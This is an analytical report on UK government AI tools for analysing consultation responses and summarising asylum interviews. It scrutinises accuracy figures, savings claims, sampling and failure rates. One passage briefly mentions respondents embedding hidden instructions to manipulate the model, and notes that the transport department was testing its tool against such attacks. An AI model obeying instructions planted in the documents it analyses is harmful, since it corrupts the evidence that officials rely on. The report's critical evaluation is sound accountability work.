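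Even two people coding responses separately can miss the same point. For example, a respondent to the water review might complain about sewage and mention that the monitor on a particular outflow pipe has been broken for two years. If both coders tick only "pollution", they agree perfectly, but nobody tells the regulator about the monitor.

Agreement scores also don't show whether errors cancel out. Several coders working on one consultation will make different mistakes, but a single model with the same average score may repeat one mistake throughout.

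### What the savings claims count

DSIT's figure of 75,000 days a year originally meant the total time people spend analysing government consultations, as PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reported. The government's October press release gave the same figure as the time Consult could help save. Consult could save all of that time only if nobody had to edit themes, check labels or read responses, and officials did all three in the cases the government cites.

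The £240 for the water review covers running the tool. The 22 hours of checking would cost roughly £800, based on the government's figures of £20 million for 75,000 days of staff time (about £267 a day). That is more than three times the running cost, though still cheap for 50,000 responses. The government did not state whether the 22 hours included editing the themes.

DSIT also claimed that Consult was 400 times cheaper than people and more than 120 times quicker. The speed figure comes from an early test in which Consult took three minutes to label a sample that took people six hours. The comparison leaves out the human work that follows, which can be large. In the Pathways to Work evaluation, reviewers made more than 100,000 checks, counting the 17,000 answers that two people reviewed. At the median of 19 seconds per check, that is about 550 hours, or 75 working days, compared with the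 government's average of 150 days for analysing a whole consultation. The consultation was unusually large and much of the checking was one-off testing, but departments that want good evidence of accuracy will have to repeat some of it.

The Department for Transport estimates that the CAT saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, after allowing for human review. Users took an average of 160 minutes to review 100 answers, so reviewing 120 answers for each of the 32 live questions would take about 100 hours, a small fraction of the claimed saving of 15,000 hours.

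The department weakened its estimate by comparing the CAT with people rigorously analysing every response, although it acknowledges that teams sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation. Without the CAT, staff would therefore not have worked some of the 15,000 hours. The projected saving of £1.5–4 million a year is also based on all 55 of the department's annual consultations being medium-sized, with about 15,000 responses each. One of the four live exercises, on net zero ports, averaged 34 responses per question, and officials read all of them.

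The department describes the freed hours as an "opportunity cost" saving, meaning staff can do other work. Highways Magazine's *DfT eyes annual savings AI consultation analysis tool* noted that many participants in the department's earlier research expected such efficiencies to lead to job losses.

### Objections from respondents

That research, from 2023, found that people were generally comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, partly because officials would still write the government's reply. But the use of AI drew objections in 2025, when the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) consulted on its code of practice for single-sex spaces and received about 50,000 responses. QueerAF's *EHRC confirms AI used for consultation about segregating Trans+ people* reported that the commission had confirmed using AI. Stonewall's *The Equality and Human Rights Commission announces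 draft Code of Practice* (2025) objected that AI had done most of the reviewing, and that many people doubted whether the consultation was meaningful. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, cited leaked memos and alleged that the commission would ignore half of the responses, according to Tabberer, in *EHRC to ‘ignore 50%’ of trans consultation responses, claim Good Law Project*.

These objections are about whether anyone at the commission read what people had written, so a good F1 score would not answer them. Similar disputes may reach local councils. In July 2026 the housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) described a pilot that uses AI to group and summarise comments on local development plans.

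### Campaigns and automated responses

Of the 50,114 responses to the water review, 48,345 came through four campaigns. The commission combined campaign answers with direct ones where the questions matched. On who should set priorities for the water system, 13,268 of the 14,756 written answers came from a joint survey by the campaign group 38 Degrees and the charity Surfers Against Sewage. The published percentages for that question therefore mostly reflect the views of the campaigns' supporters, who may differ from the public and the other respondents.

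Where the wording differed, the commission analysed the answers separately, and the results could differ substantially. On the government's role in directing the water industry, the most common theme among 1,112 direct answers was nationalisation, at 28%. Among 13,330 campaign answers it was "human rights and universal access", at 47%, and nationalisation was not in the top five. Campaign supporters may have had different priorities, or similar demands may have had different names in the separate lists of themes.

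The Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, counted each template response as an individual response if the sender had added their own comments. It separately analysed surveys with different questions, 367 postcards and a petition. A theme in a template gains one count for every person who sends the template, so the theme's total partly measures how well the organisation behind it mobilised its members.

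Campaign responses come from real people, but consultations can also receive fraudulent ones. In October 2023 a consultation on tobacco and vaping received 118,756 responses, of which the Department of Health and Social Care identified 90,835 as fraudulent, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026), an account of research by the universities of Edinburgh and Bath. Nearly all the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. If officials had counted the fraudulent responses, support would have appeared to be below 20%. The researchers could not establish who had organised the fraud.

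Officials noticed that the submissions arrived rapidly from a small group of internet addresses and repeated much of the same wording, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. Both outlets call the senders AI bots, but a simple script could have produced the same pattern. Excluding responses for repetition alone would miss any that an LLM had reworded, and would also exclude people who had used a charity's template.

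In an interview for *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggested limiting each citizen to one submission. That would require some proof of identity, which could put genuine respondents off. Respondents can also try to manipulate the analysis by including hidden or open instructions to the model in their submissions. The Department for Transport was still testing the CAT against such attacks when it published its evaluation.

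## The 2024 pilot of the asylum interview summary tool

The Home Office piloted Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) in two asylum units between May and October 2024. Specialists checked the summaries, caseworkers recorded how long they spent on transcripts and gave their opinions, and reviewers assessed some of the decisions. Evaluators had tested the consultation tools by counting matching labels, but the Home Office could not do this with ACS because it writes free text.

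The Home Office published the results in a short research note in April 2025. It had not replaced them by October 2026, when a spokesperson told WIRED that the department was committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### What ACS takes in and gives out

ACS works from the finished transcript, not the audio, and gives the decision-maker a short summary. A mistake by the interpreter or note-taker can therefore end up in the summary. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the British digital rights group commissioned from three barristers, says that the Home Office is gradually introducing automated transcription for these interviews. The barristers found no public information about its accuracy.

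The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. The barristers could not see how disclosure would create these risks. An applicant who answers a caseworker's questions aloud has much less opportunity to insert instructions for the model than someone writing a consultation response. The prompt's wording matters because instructions to summarise the basis of the claim in one page will lead the model to omit different facts than instructions to list every date, place and named person.

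Most public information about how the tool works comes from Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), which draws on freedom of information requests. The group reports that the model runs on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry platform, that Amazon's cloud stores the data, and that the Home Office developed the tool with the company Methods Analytics, but Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* describes the tool as developed internally. Both accounts could be true if the company's staff worked alongside civil servants.

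The Home Office also told the group that ACS does not learn from its users. This means a caseworker who spots a mistake does not improve the next summary. Open Rights Group objects that the tool could still change, because Microsoft regularly replaces its model versions and the Home Office can edit the prompt. The objection is sound, but it doesn't contradict the Home Office's statement.

### GPT-4 or GPT-4o

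The Home Office has publicly described the model only as a large language model. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that no published government document names it. Other accounts conflict and rely largely on documents that campaigners obtained.

Sources disagree about which model the summary tool used. In January 2026, Open Rights Group named GPT-4, and "ChatGPT-4" in the press release for its legal opinion, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. In June, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the group and SOAS University of London, named GPT-4o, as did the group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* in October. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED cited the group's documents later that month and reported that the tool used the 2023 GPT-4 model. Computing had also named GPT-4.

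GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the pilot began. The Home Office may have switched from one to the other during or after the pilot, or the campaigners may at first have used "GPT-4" loosely for the whole family. GPT-4o is more likely to be the model in use in 2026, since the group settled on that name after months of further requests, but that doesn't establish which model wrote the pilot summaries. If the Home Office changed models afterwards, its published results are for a different tool from the one caseworkers now have. Both models are also several generations old by late 2026, so the pilot's error rate is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

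### The missing references

The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. Some caseworkers told interviewers that they saved very little time because they had to search the whole transcript to confirm one sentence of the summary. The Home Office says that the designers deliberately left out references to the transcript to make the pilot less technically complex, and that it could revisit the choice.

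References would help readers catch fabrications more than omissions. In the shopkeeper example, a reader who checked the page cited for the invented police report would find no such report there, but the summary would have no page number for the visit it left out.

The barristers who advised Open Rights Group call the lack of references a missing safeguard. They also ask why the Home Office wanted a summary when a tool could have produced an index, such as a list of the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. The decision-maker would then read the applicant's own words. An index could still miss a paragraph, and a reader who trusted it might not notice. But it would not reword anything, so it would largely avoid fabrication and distortion.

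Open Rights Group has sometimes attributed this problem to the wrong tool. In its January paper, it said the complaint about references came from the pilot of Asylum Policy Search, the Home Office's separate tool for country information. The legal opinion assumed that both tools had the same design. The Home Office reported the complaint only for ACS.

### How the pilot worked

The Home Office chose two decision-making units because they were available. In each of two eight-week phases, some decision-makers in those units used ACS while a smaller comparison group worked without it.

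| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June 2024 | September–October 2024 |
| Decision-makers with ACS | 60 | 45 |
| Decision-makers without ACS | 15 | 15 |
| Survey replies from ACS users | 26 (43%) | 6 (13%) |
| Interviews with ACS users | None | 11 |

The Home Office left out the second survey because six replies were too few to be useful. The survey results therefore describe the first phase, while the interviews took place after the second. The Home Office did not say whether it had changed the tool in between.

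Participants had to log each case they worked on. Over both phases, the ACS users logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95. That is about 3.2 cases per person per phase in both groups (334 ÷ 105 and 95 ÷ 30), which is not many for eight weeks. Either few of their cases fell within the pilot, or participants did not log them all.

The Home Office did not explain how it chose who would get the tool or say that the choice was random. This matters most for the time saving, because the people without ACS would have taken longer anyway if they had longer transcripts or had conducted fewer of the interviews themselves. The Home Office reported that the two groups in its pilot of the policy search tool had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but it reported no such comparison for ACS.

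### The summaries that specialists removed

Technical specialists checked each summary before any caseworker saw it. They judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or missing information, and removed them from the pilot. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

The Home Office gave only the percentage of summaries removed. If the 334 logged cases were all the summaries that passed, the total was about 367, of which 91% passed and specialists removed about 33. If the 334 also included cases whose summaries the specialists had rejected, they removed about 30. Allowing only for chance, totals this small are consistent with an underlying removal rate of about 6% to 12%.

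The Home Office also did not publish a breakdown of the faults. The 33 or so summaries may have contained fabrications, distortions or omissions, and the faults may have ranged from a wrong date to a missing account of torture. Open Rights Group points out that the public also cannot tell whether faults were more common for certain nationalities or languages, or in complex cases.

The true share of faulty summaries could have been higher than 9%, because the specialists may have missed some omissions. The Home Office did not say how closely its specialists read the transcripts, or whether they had ever decided asylum claims. The true share could also have been lower, because strict specialists may have removed summaries over errors too minor to matter.

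The pilot also lacked a human benchmark. Caseworkers leave things out too when they condense a transcript into notes, and the same specialists could have checked a set of those notes alongside the tool's summaries without knowing which were which. The tool's 9% failure rate would look good if people had failed 15% of the time, but bad if they had failed 2% of the time. The evaluations of Consult and the Department for Transport's tool made flawed comparisons, but they at least measured how far two people disagreed.

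In April 2026 an MP asked about the benchmarking, validation and error rates of the asylum tools. The minister, Norris (2026), replied in *Asylum*. For benchmarking, he gave the number of logged cases, which is a sample size and not a standard of accuracy. He said the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. For error rates, he gave the 9% figure and the 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries. The 23% is a share of users, not of summaries, so it can't be an error rate.

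### The 23 minutes

Caseworkers with ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than those without it, a saving of 32%. The Home Office did not publish the two averages, but they follow from these figures:

Without ACS: 23 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 72 minutes

With ACS: 72 − 23 = 49 minutes

That is a substantial saving on one task, and the survey and interviews support the finding that people found the tool quicker. But the caseworkers reported their own times, and they knew whether they were using a tool meant to save time. The comparison group had only 15 people in each phase, so one slow reader could shift the result. If everyone logged the same number of cases, a person who took an hour longer per case than the rest would raise the group's average by four minutes.

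Removing the faulty summaries may have affected the times too. Long or confused transcripts are probably harder for a model to summarise and take people longer to read. If the specialists' check removed such cases from the ACS group's figures, while similar cases stayed in the comparison group's, ACS would appear to save more time than it did. For example, if 9% of the comparison group's transcripts were like this and took two hours each, the rest would average about 67 minutes instead of 72, and five of the 23 minutes would come from the difference in cases.

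The saving also excludes the specialists' time. Saving 23 minutes on each of 334 cases adds up to about 128 hours. If the specialists checked 367 summaries, the pilot would have saved time overall only if they spent less than 21 minutes on each. Checking a summary properly against a 50-page transcript would probably take longer than that. A department can reasonably spend extra time on checks during a trial, but the time saved in ordinary use depends on how many of those checks it keeps.

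Ministers have used the figure without these qualifications. According to Byline Times' *Why the Home Office's 'AI Asylum Success Story' Was Anything But*, Angela Eagle, then the asylum minister, told the radio station LBC that the government could cut the time it takes to summarise cases by nearly a third. The pilot measured the time spent reviewing transcripts, which is only part of the work on a case. In March 2026, Norris cited the 23-minute figure when asked about the merits of using AI to process claims.

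According to the same article, the government had also told the media that AI would save 44 years of working time. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is about 70,000 hours. Saving 23 minutes on each of the 90,686 cases awaiting a first decision at the end of 2024 would save about 35,000 hours, so the claim probably included savings from the policy search tool, a larger number of cases, or both. The Home Office was more careful in its evaluation, saying it needed a larger sample and the full deployment costs before it could judge value for money.

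### Decision quality

Reviewers examined a dip sample, a small selection of cases from each group, to find out whether ACS affected the decisions. They recorded their assessments in Calibre, the quality assurance tool that the Home Office's asylum teams already use. The proportion of "sustained" decisions was similar with and without ACS, and none of the reviewers' reasons for not sustaining a decision related to ACS.

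The Home Office does not define "sustained", but it mentions reviewers' reasons for not sustaining some decisions, so the word seems to mean that a reviewer thought the decision should stand. In their legal opinion for Open Rights Group, barristers instead interpret the test as checking whether a similar proportion of cases in each group reached the same outcome. That would have been a weaker test, because asylum can be granted equally often in both groups even if the wrong people are refused in one. On either reading, the barristers' main criticism holds, because they wanted the Home Office to measure how many relevant facts the summaries captured or missed, and the review of decisions did not do that.

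Neither the size of the dip sample nor the proportion of sustained decisions is public. Even a review of every logged case would have missed a moderate decline in quality. If reviewers normally sustain 90% of decisions, the rates for groups of 334 and 95 cases could differ by about seven percentage points in either direction through chance. The Home Office would therefore have been unable to tell if ACS had lowered the rate from 90% to 85%. A dip sample would have been even less sensitive.

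The check also tested the tool only after specialists had removed the worst summaries they could find, so nobody learned what caseworkers would have done with them. A caseworker might have noticed a gap in the summary and gone back to the transcript, or might have refused a claim because of it. Those cases would have been the best test of whether human decision-makers catch the tool's mistakes. The favourable result therefore applies to ACS only when a specialist checks every summary, and the Home Office dropped that screening when it introduced the tool nationally in 2026.

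The evidence on whether people relied too heavily on the summaries comes from 11 interviews. None of those caseworkers felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so, because it did not replace any stage of the process. They may have been right, but a caseworker who overlooked a fact because the summary omitted it would not know this had happened, so interviews cannot rule it out. Users also said the summary introduced them to the basis of the claim, and that first impression can affect which parts of the transcript they read closely.

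The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups for the most common nationality. It acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test every characteristic. If the most common nationality made up a fifth of the cases, for instance, the comparison group would have had only 19 cases of that nationality.

### The survey and how the press reported it

The survey percentages rest on 26 people. Each one corresponds to a whole number of respondents:

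| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| The summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
| They would continue to use the tool | 65% | 17 |
| The summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |
| They were not fully confident in the summary | 23% | 6 |

The opinions of the other 34 ACS users in that phase are unknown. The share of users with doubts could be anywhere from 10% (6 of 60), if all 34 were fully confident, to 67% (40 of 60), if none were. The six users' doubts still matter because the summaries they were judging had already passed the specialists' check. The Home Office thought their answers would need to be explored further in a full rollout.

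Twenty people said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 15 did not say that it gave them the right amount of information, so at least nine people must belong to both groups. The Home Office did not report how many of the 15 wanted more detail and how many wanted less. Those who wanted more may have noticed omissions, while those who wanted less may have found the summary too long.

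Press accounts turned this answer into a finding about accuracy. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported in May 2025 that less than half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them the correct information. A week later, Byline Times cited Context but reported that half of them had said the information was incorrect. The campaign group Foxglove republished the article, by Campbell, on its site as *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*. No published survey result supports either version. Eleven people had approved of the amount of information. The survey question closest to accuracy was about confidence, and six people had doubts.

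Reports also tended to exaggerate what the 9% figure meant. Byline Times described the summaries as "so faulty" that they had to be removed from the study, and Computing wrote of "serious errors". The Home Office had published nothing about the severity of the errors, though some may have been serious. Computing also attributed the figure to documents that Foxglove had obtained under freedom of information law, although it had been on the government's website since April 2025.

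### How the Home Office and its critics read the results

The Home Office concluded that ACS could save time and that users' experience had been positive overall. In its first summary of the findings, it wrote that the tools "did not appear" to affect decisions, but in the conclusion it wrote that ACS "did not impact on decision quality". The evidence supports only the first, more cautious wording. News coverage was favourable at first, as the title of EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* suggests.

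Critics mostly objected to the 9% rate of faulty summaries. The Home Office calls it a small proportion, while the barristers who advised Open Rights Group call it worryingly high because a mistake could send someone back to persecution. At that rate, with one summary per case, the 90,686 cases waiting at the end of 2024 would have produced about 8,200 faulty summaries. Many would have done no harm because the fault was minor or the caseworker read the transcript, but the pilot provides no way to estimate how many would have changed a decision.

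Enver Solomon, chief executive of the Refugee Council, told Context that earlier attempts to process claims faster had led to poor first decisions and more appeals. If ACS caused even a few more wrongful refusals, the appeals could take up much of the time it saved. Foxglove wanted the Home Office to halt the rollout until it explained how it would deal with the errors. Campbell did give the department some credit for running a trial and publishing the results, which it had not always done with earlier tools.

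The Home Office's own recommendations address several of these objections. It advised fixing the limitations found in the pilot before any full rollout, monitoring accuracy and quality closely at first, and fully evaluating the tool after deployment. It also wanted to check whether the effects differed between types of case. In March 2026 the barristers could find no public information on whether the Home Office had fixed the limitations. The following month, Norris told Parliament that ACS had undergone user acceptance testing, in which intended users try out a system before launch. He referred back to the pilot for evidence of how well it worked.

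## The asylum summary tool after national rollout in 2026

The Home Office gave all its asylum caseworkers access to ACS from 27 April 2026, but no longer screened every summary as it had in the pilot. Specialists checked only a small sample, and 22% of those summaries failed their first review. These figures are public because campaigners and MPs spent six months asking for them.

### The launch

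Ministers gave Parliament conflicting accounts of the launch. On 24 March Norris said that ACS was awaiting "operationalisation", and on 21 April he described it as "still in development and testing". In one answer dated 28 April, he said that the tool had become operational the day before, but in another of the same date he said that it had "not yet been operationalised". The first answer contains the words "as of today 27/04", so officials probably drafted the two on different days and did not reconcile them.

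It was also unclear how the tool was being monitored. On 21 April Norris told MPs that "comprehensive monitoring" was in place for both asylum tools, ACS and Asylum Policy Search (APS), which finds and summarises country information. A week later, with ACS already in use, he said its evaluation and feedback arrangements were still "being set out".

One MP asked what the department was doing to stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris said caseworkers must read all the evidence, and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. Those checks take place after the caseworker has used the summary, and he did not describe any check on the summaries.

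Another MP asked about operating procedures and guidance for both tools. Norris replied that caseworkers had received comprehensive training on APS, which had no standard operating procedure, and that all staff had to complete a general course called "AI for all" in 2025. He mentioned no training or guidance specific to ACS, which was due to launch within weeks.

Norris also contradicted the barristers' account of automated transcription, saying in April that the department was not using AI to transcribe asylum interviews. If he was right, ACS summaries do not yet contain errors from speech recognition software.

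Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, told MPs that the department intended to publish updated equality assessments once ACS was fully in use. In late October, Illingworth reported that the department had still not published them.

### Open Rights Group's investigation

Two MPs, Labour's Bell Ribeiro-Addy and the Green Party's Carla Denyer, worked with Open Rights Group to find out how the Home Office was using the tools. Between March and August 2026 they tabled eleven written questions and sent two letters. Norris replied by letter in June, and his successor, Anna Turley, in August. Illingworth also counts ten freedom of information requests, five of which the Home Office refused because answering would cost too much. Some of the replies are on WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes such requests and the responses to them.

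Open Rights Group published its findings on 12 October 2026. It had obtained the results of the specialists' checks, but the Home Office had refused to release details of staff training and had released only redacted data protection assessments. The group also complained that ministers' letters and freedom of information replies gave conflicting accounts of the training and testing. The Information Commission, which regulates data protection and freedom of information, is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell the group how it trained staff and how they use the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a WIRED article.

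### How specialists mark a summary

After the rollout, Home Office staff whom the department calls subject matter experts check ACS summaries, marking each one on a form with five criteria. In a September freedom of information reply, which Illingworth quotes, the Home Office said a summary fails if the expert judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for consistency.

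Consistency means factual agreement with the transcript, so a summary with serious fabrications or distortions should score low. Specialists separately score relevance, which covers whether the summary includes the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail.

The summary of the shopkeeper's interview that left out the militiaman's visit to the uncle's house would score well on consistency, because everything in it agrees with the transcript. It also shows a caseworker what kind of claim this is, so a specialist could reasonably call it useful for orientation. It would then pass even if the specialist gave it the lowest score for relevance. A summary that never mentioned the militia would probably fail, because it would be useless for orientation. The usefulness test can therefore catch large omissions, but it may not catch a single missing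 fact that decides the claim.

The pass mark may also let through some inaccurate summaries. Scales of this kind often run from 1 to 5, and if this one does, a summary that scores 3 for consistency passes. A summary that invented the shopkeeper's police report but was otherwise accurate might lose only a point or two.

The Home Office could defend the pass mark by pointing out that it describes ACS as an introduction to the case and requires caseworkers to read the transcript as well. A caseworker who does so will come across the visit to the uncle's house even if the summary omits it, so the omission will do little harm. The pass mark is reasonable if caseworkers read transcripts in full, but too lenient if they rely on the summary. The relevance scores would give a much better idea of how often ACS omits important facts. Specialists have already recorded these scores, so the department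 could publish them with little extra work.

### What they found in 203 summaries

Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%). Any summary that fails or is flagged goes to a second review. Specialists had reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed.

The 139 passes and 45 failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained. Specialists may have flagged these without passing or failing them. In that case, 64 summaries (45 + 19) should have gone to second review, and eight of those were perhaps still waiting for one. The published figures would also fit if the 19 were incomplete forms.

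The failure rate depends on how one treats these 19 and the second review. The ranges below allow for chance, assuming the Home Office picked the 203 summaries at random.

| What counts as a failure | Calculation | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the first review | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17–28% |
| Failed the first review, leaving out the unexplained 19 | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19–31% |
| Failed the first review, if all 19 were failures | 64 of 203 | 32% | 26–38% |
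| Failed the second review | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11–20% |

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group as saying that specialists judged "22% and 15%" of the sample unfit for use across the two reviews. The two figures cannot be added together because many of the same summaries failed both reviews.

There is a good case for using 15% if the second review is meant to settle doubtful cases, because that review confirmed 30 failures. But the true rate could be higher, since the second review can correct mistakes mainly in one direction. A summary that a specialist wrongly fails goes to a colleague, who may overturn the result, but one that is wrongly passed normally gets no second review unless somebody flags it. The 15% figure therefore leaves out some unjustified failures but includes few of those that the first reviewers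 missed.

The second review also suggests that specialists often disagree. If the 56 summaries that got a second review included all 45 failures, the other 11 had only been flagged. Since 26 of the 56 passed the second time, at least 15 of the original failures, or a third, must have been overturned. Some disagreement is normal, as it was among the people who labelled consultation responses, but it means that the failure rate depends partly on who does the marking.

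The sample may not have been random. Open Rights Group calls it dip sampling, but that term does not specify how staff chose the summaries. If they picked long or complicated cases because those seemed riskier, 22% would overstate the failure rate across all cases. If they took whatever was easiest to find, 22% could be too high or too low. The four-month total also does not show whether the failure rate changed over time. The Home Office told the group that the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration", so ACS may have been better or worse in July than in May. A monthly breakdown would help to show which.

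There is little public information about why the summaries failed. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported that the reasons often included factual errors or misrepresentations. This suggests many failed on accuracy and not just usefulness, but it doesn't show how serious the errors were.

### Comparing 22% with the pilot's 9%

Open Rights Group describes both 22% and 15% as significantly higher than the 9% in the pilot. The difference between 22% and 9% is too large to be due to chance. The difference between 15% and 9% is less certain, though chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred if the pilot covered about 367 summaries, as its published figures suggest. Both calculations assume that the two groups of specialists were measuring the same thing, which is probably untrue.

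| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Technical specialists | Subject matter experts |
| How many summaries | All of them | 203 |
| Reason for failing | Inaccurate, or had missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| Where the cases came from | Two decision-making units | All asylum caseworkers |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review |

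Some of these differences would raise the later figure. A summary that is accurate and complete but too vague or badly organised to be useful would fail only under the 2026 rule. Subject matter experts may also notice problems that technical specialists overlook. National use covers a wider range of cases, some of which may be harder to summarise than those in the two pilot units.

The 2026 rule would also lower the failure rate, because a summary with an important omission can pass. Norris told Parliament that in the pilot, missing information was enough for specialists to remove a summary. Specialists using that standard might have failed some of the 139 summaries that passed in 2026.

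ACS may have got worse after the pilot, but the figures don't establish that. They undermine the Home Office's use of 9% as evidence of how the tool performs in practice. That figure was the only one available when Norris gave it to MPs in April, but since the summer the department has had a newer, less favourable result from live use, based on its own staff's judgement.

Losing the pilot's screening matters at least as much as the change in the rate. If the sample is representative, about one in five summaries that caseworkers received after the rollout would have failed the Home Office's first review.

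### Did specialists check only 0.3% of summaries?

Open Rights Group says that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries ACS generated between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS generated, so the group based its percentage on an estimate of cases. According to Illingworth, the Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months, and the 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that total.

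ACS went live on 27 April, so by the end of July caseworkers had used it for a little over three months, not four. At 17,515 cases a month, that makes about 55,000 cases, and the share becomes 0.4%.

The monthly figure may be a poor guide to the number of summaries. At that rate, the Home Office would have cleared the 90,686 cases awaiting a first decision at the end of 2024 in just over five months, so "handling" a case may mean doing any work on it. If so, the same claim could count in several months. Some claims also end without an interview, and others have two transcripts. If ACS had produced 20,000 summaries by the end of July, specialists would have checked 1% of them.

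Whichever figure is right, specialists checked very few summaries, about 15 a week for the whole country. A sample of 203 is reasonable for estimating the failure rate, since a random sample of that size is almost as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 10,000. The Home Office could learn from the checks that about a fifth of summaries were failing. But checking 1% of summaries does almost nothing to protect individual applicants, because the other 99% go to caseworkers unchecked.

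Nobody routinely checks an ACS summary before a caseworker uses it, and the Home Office's regular quality checks on casework leave the summaries out. In June, when MPs asked about quality assurance, Norris pointed to a monthly check on whether caseworkers had read all the evidence. Illingworth reports that Turley confirmed six weeks later that this check does not cover the summary. Open Rights Group's claim that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries is still too strong, because the same list of findings includes the specialists' checks and their results.

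### Seven reports to the feedback inbox

Caseworkers who notice a bad summary can report it to a dedicated inbox. The inbox received seven reports in four months, according to a freedom of information reply that Illingworth cites.

All caseworkers together reported seven faulty summaries, far fewer than the specialists' results imply. The specialists found 45 failures by reading about 15 summaries a week. If ACS had produced only 10,000 summaries by the end of July, then at the lower failure rate of 15%, caseworkers would have received about 1,500 faulty summaries and reported about one in 200. With more summaries or a higher failure rate, the proportion reported would be smaller.

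Illingworth argues that voluntary reporting always misses most problems, so the number is evidence about the inbox and not about the summaries. That is broadly right, but the inbox can't show whether caseworkers missed the faults altogether. They may have noticed many of them, relied on the transcript instead, and not reported them. That would be reassuring for applicants, though it would deprive the developers of useful information.

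The Home Office could fairly easily look at the decisions in the 45 cases whose summaries failed the first review and check whether the caseworkers had noticed what the summaries got wrong or left out.

### Fewer decisions and longer waits

Ministers justified the tools partly by saying they would save time. Open Rights Group compared Home Office statistics since April 2026 with the same period in 2025. It found that the average monthly number of initial decisions had fallen by about 42%, and the average time between the main interview and the decision had risen by 29%. The group used these figures to question whether the tools had delivered the promised efficiency, but they cannot show whether ACS sped up or slowed down the work.

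The 2025 figures are a high starting point. In September 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the government had doubled the rate of decision-making. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported that the number of people waiting for an initial decision then halved in the year to June 2026. A department with a much shorter queue may make fewer decisions even if its staff work just as fast.

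A shorter queue can also raise the average wait. As caseworkers clear the straightforward claims, difficult and long-delayed ones make up more of what remains. Suppose an office decides 90 straightforward claims, which take 100 days each from interview to decision, and 10 difficult ones, which take 400 days each. The average wait is 130 days. A year later, the office has fewer straightforward claims left, so it decides 45 of those and 13 difficult ones, and each kind takes as long as before. The office now makes 42% fewer decisions, and its average wait has risen 29% to 167 days. These numbers are invented to match the real changes, but they show that both changes can happen without anyone working more slowly.

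Staffing also affects output. Lord Hanson said that the Home Office had the equivalent of 2,028 full-time asylum caseworkers at the end of December 2025. Turnover was high. The Chief Inspector, Tuckett, put the annual rate at 42.2% for the period from April 2024 to May 2025, while Ridley (2026), in *Letter from the Second Permanent Secretary at the Home Office*, gave 22% for the year to December 2025, the lowest since 2020/21. If turnover really fell that much, a more experienced workforce should have made more decisions rather than fewer. A proper comparison would need the number of caseworkers in post from April to July in each year and the share of their time spent on initial decisions.

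The rules also changed shortly before the launch. The government introduced reviews of refugee protection every 30 months, and according to a ministerial answer in Beyond The Vote's *Written questions*, different rules apply to new claims from 2 March 2026. Most claims that caseworkers decided that spring were probably made before that date, but learning a new system may have taken some of their time.

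ACS is unlikely to have caused a change as large as 42% in either direction. If a caseworker spends 15 hours on a claim, including the interview, research and decision letter, the 23-minute saving found in the pilot is less than 3% of that time. Ordinary changes in staffing or in the mix of cases could easily hide it. It is also hard to see how an optional reading aid could cut the number of decisions by two-fifths. If decisions rose in 2027, ministers would have the same difficulty crediting AI.

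A better test would compare similar caseworkers with and without the tool over the same months. The Home Office could have done this by introducing ACS in some units before others. Instead, it gave all caseworkers access, so it lost the comparison group that had been one of the pilot's better features.

### The Home Office's reply and a possible inspection

In a statement to WIRED, reproduced by Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson responded to the findings by saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson added that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that the department regularly monitors their performance. The specialists' sample supports the claim about monitoring. However, the statement, as reported, does not address the 22% that failed, and requiring a person to make the decision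 does not make the summary they are given more accurate.

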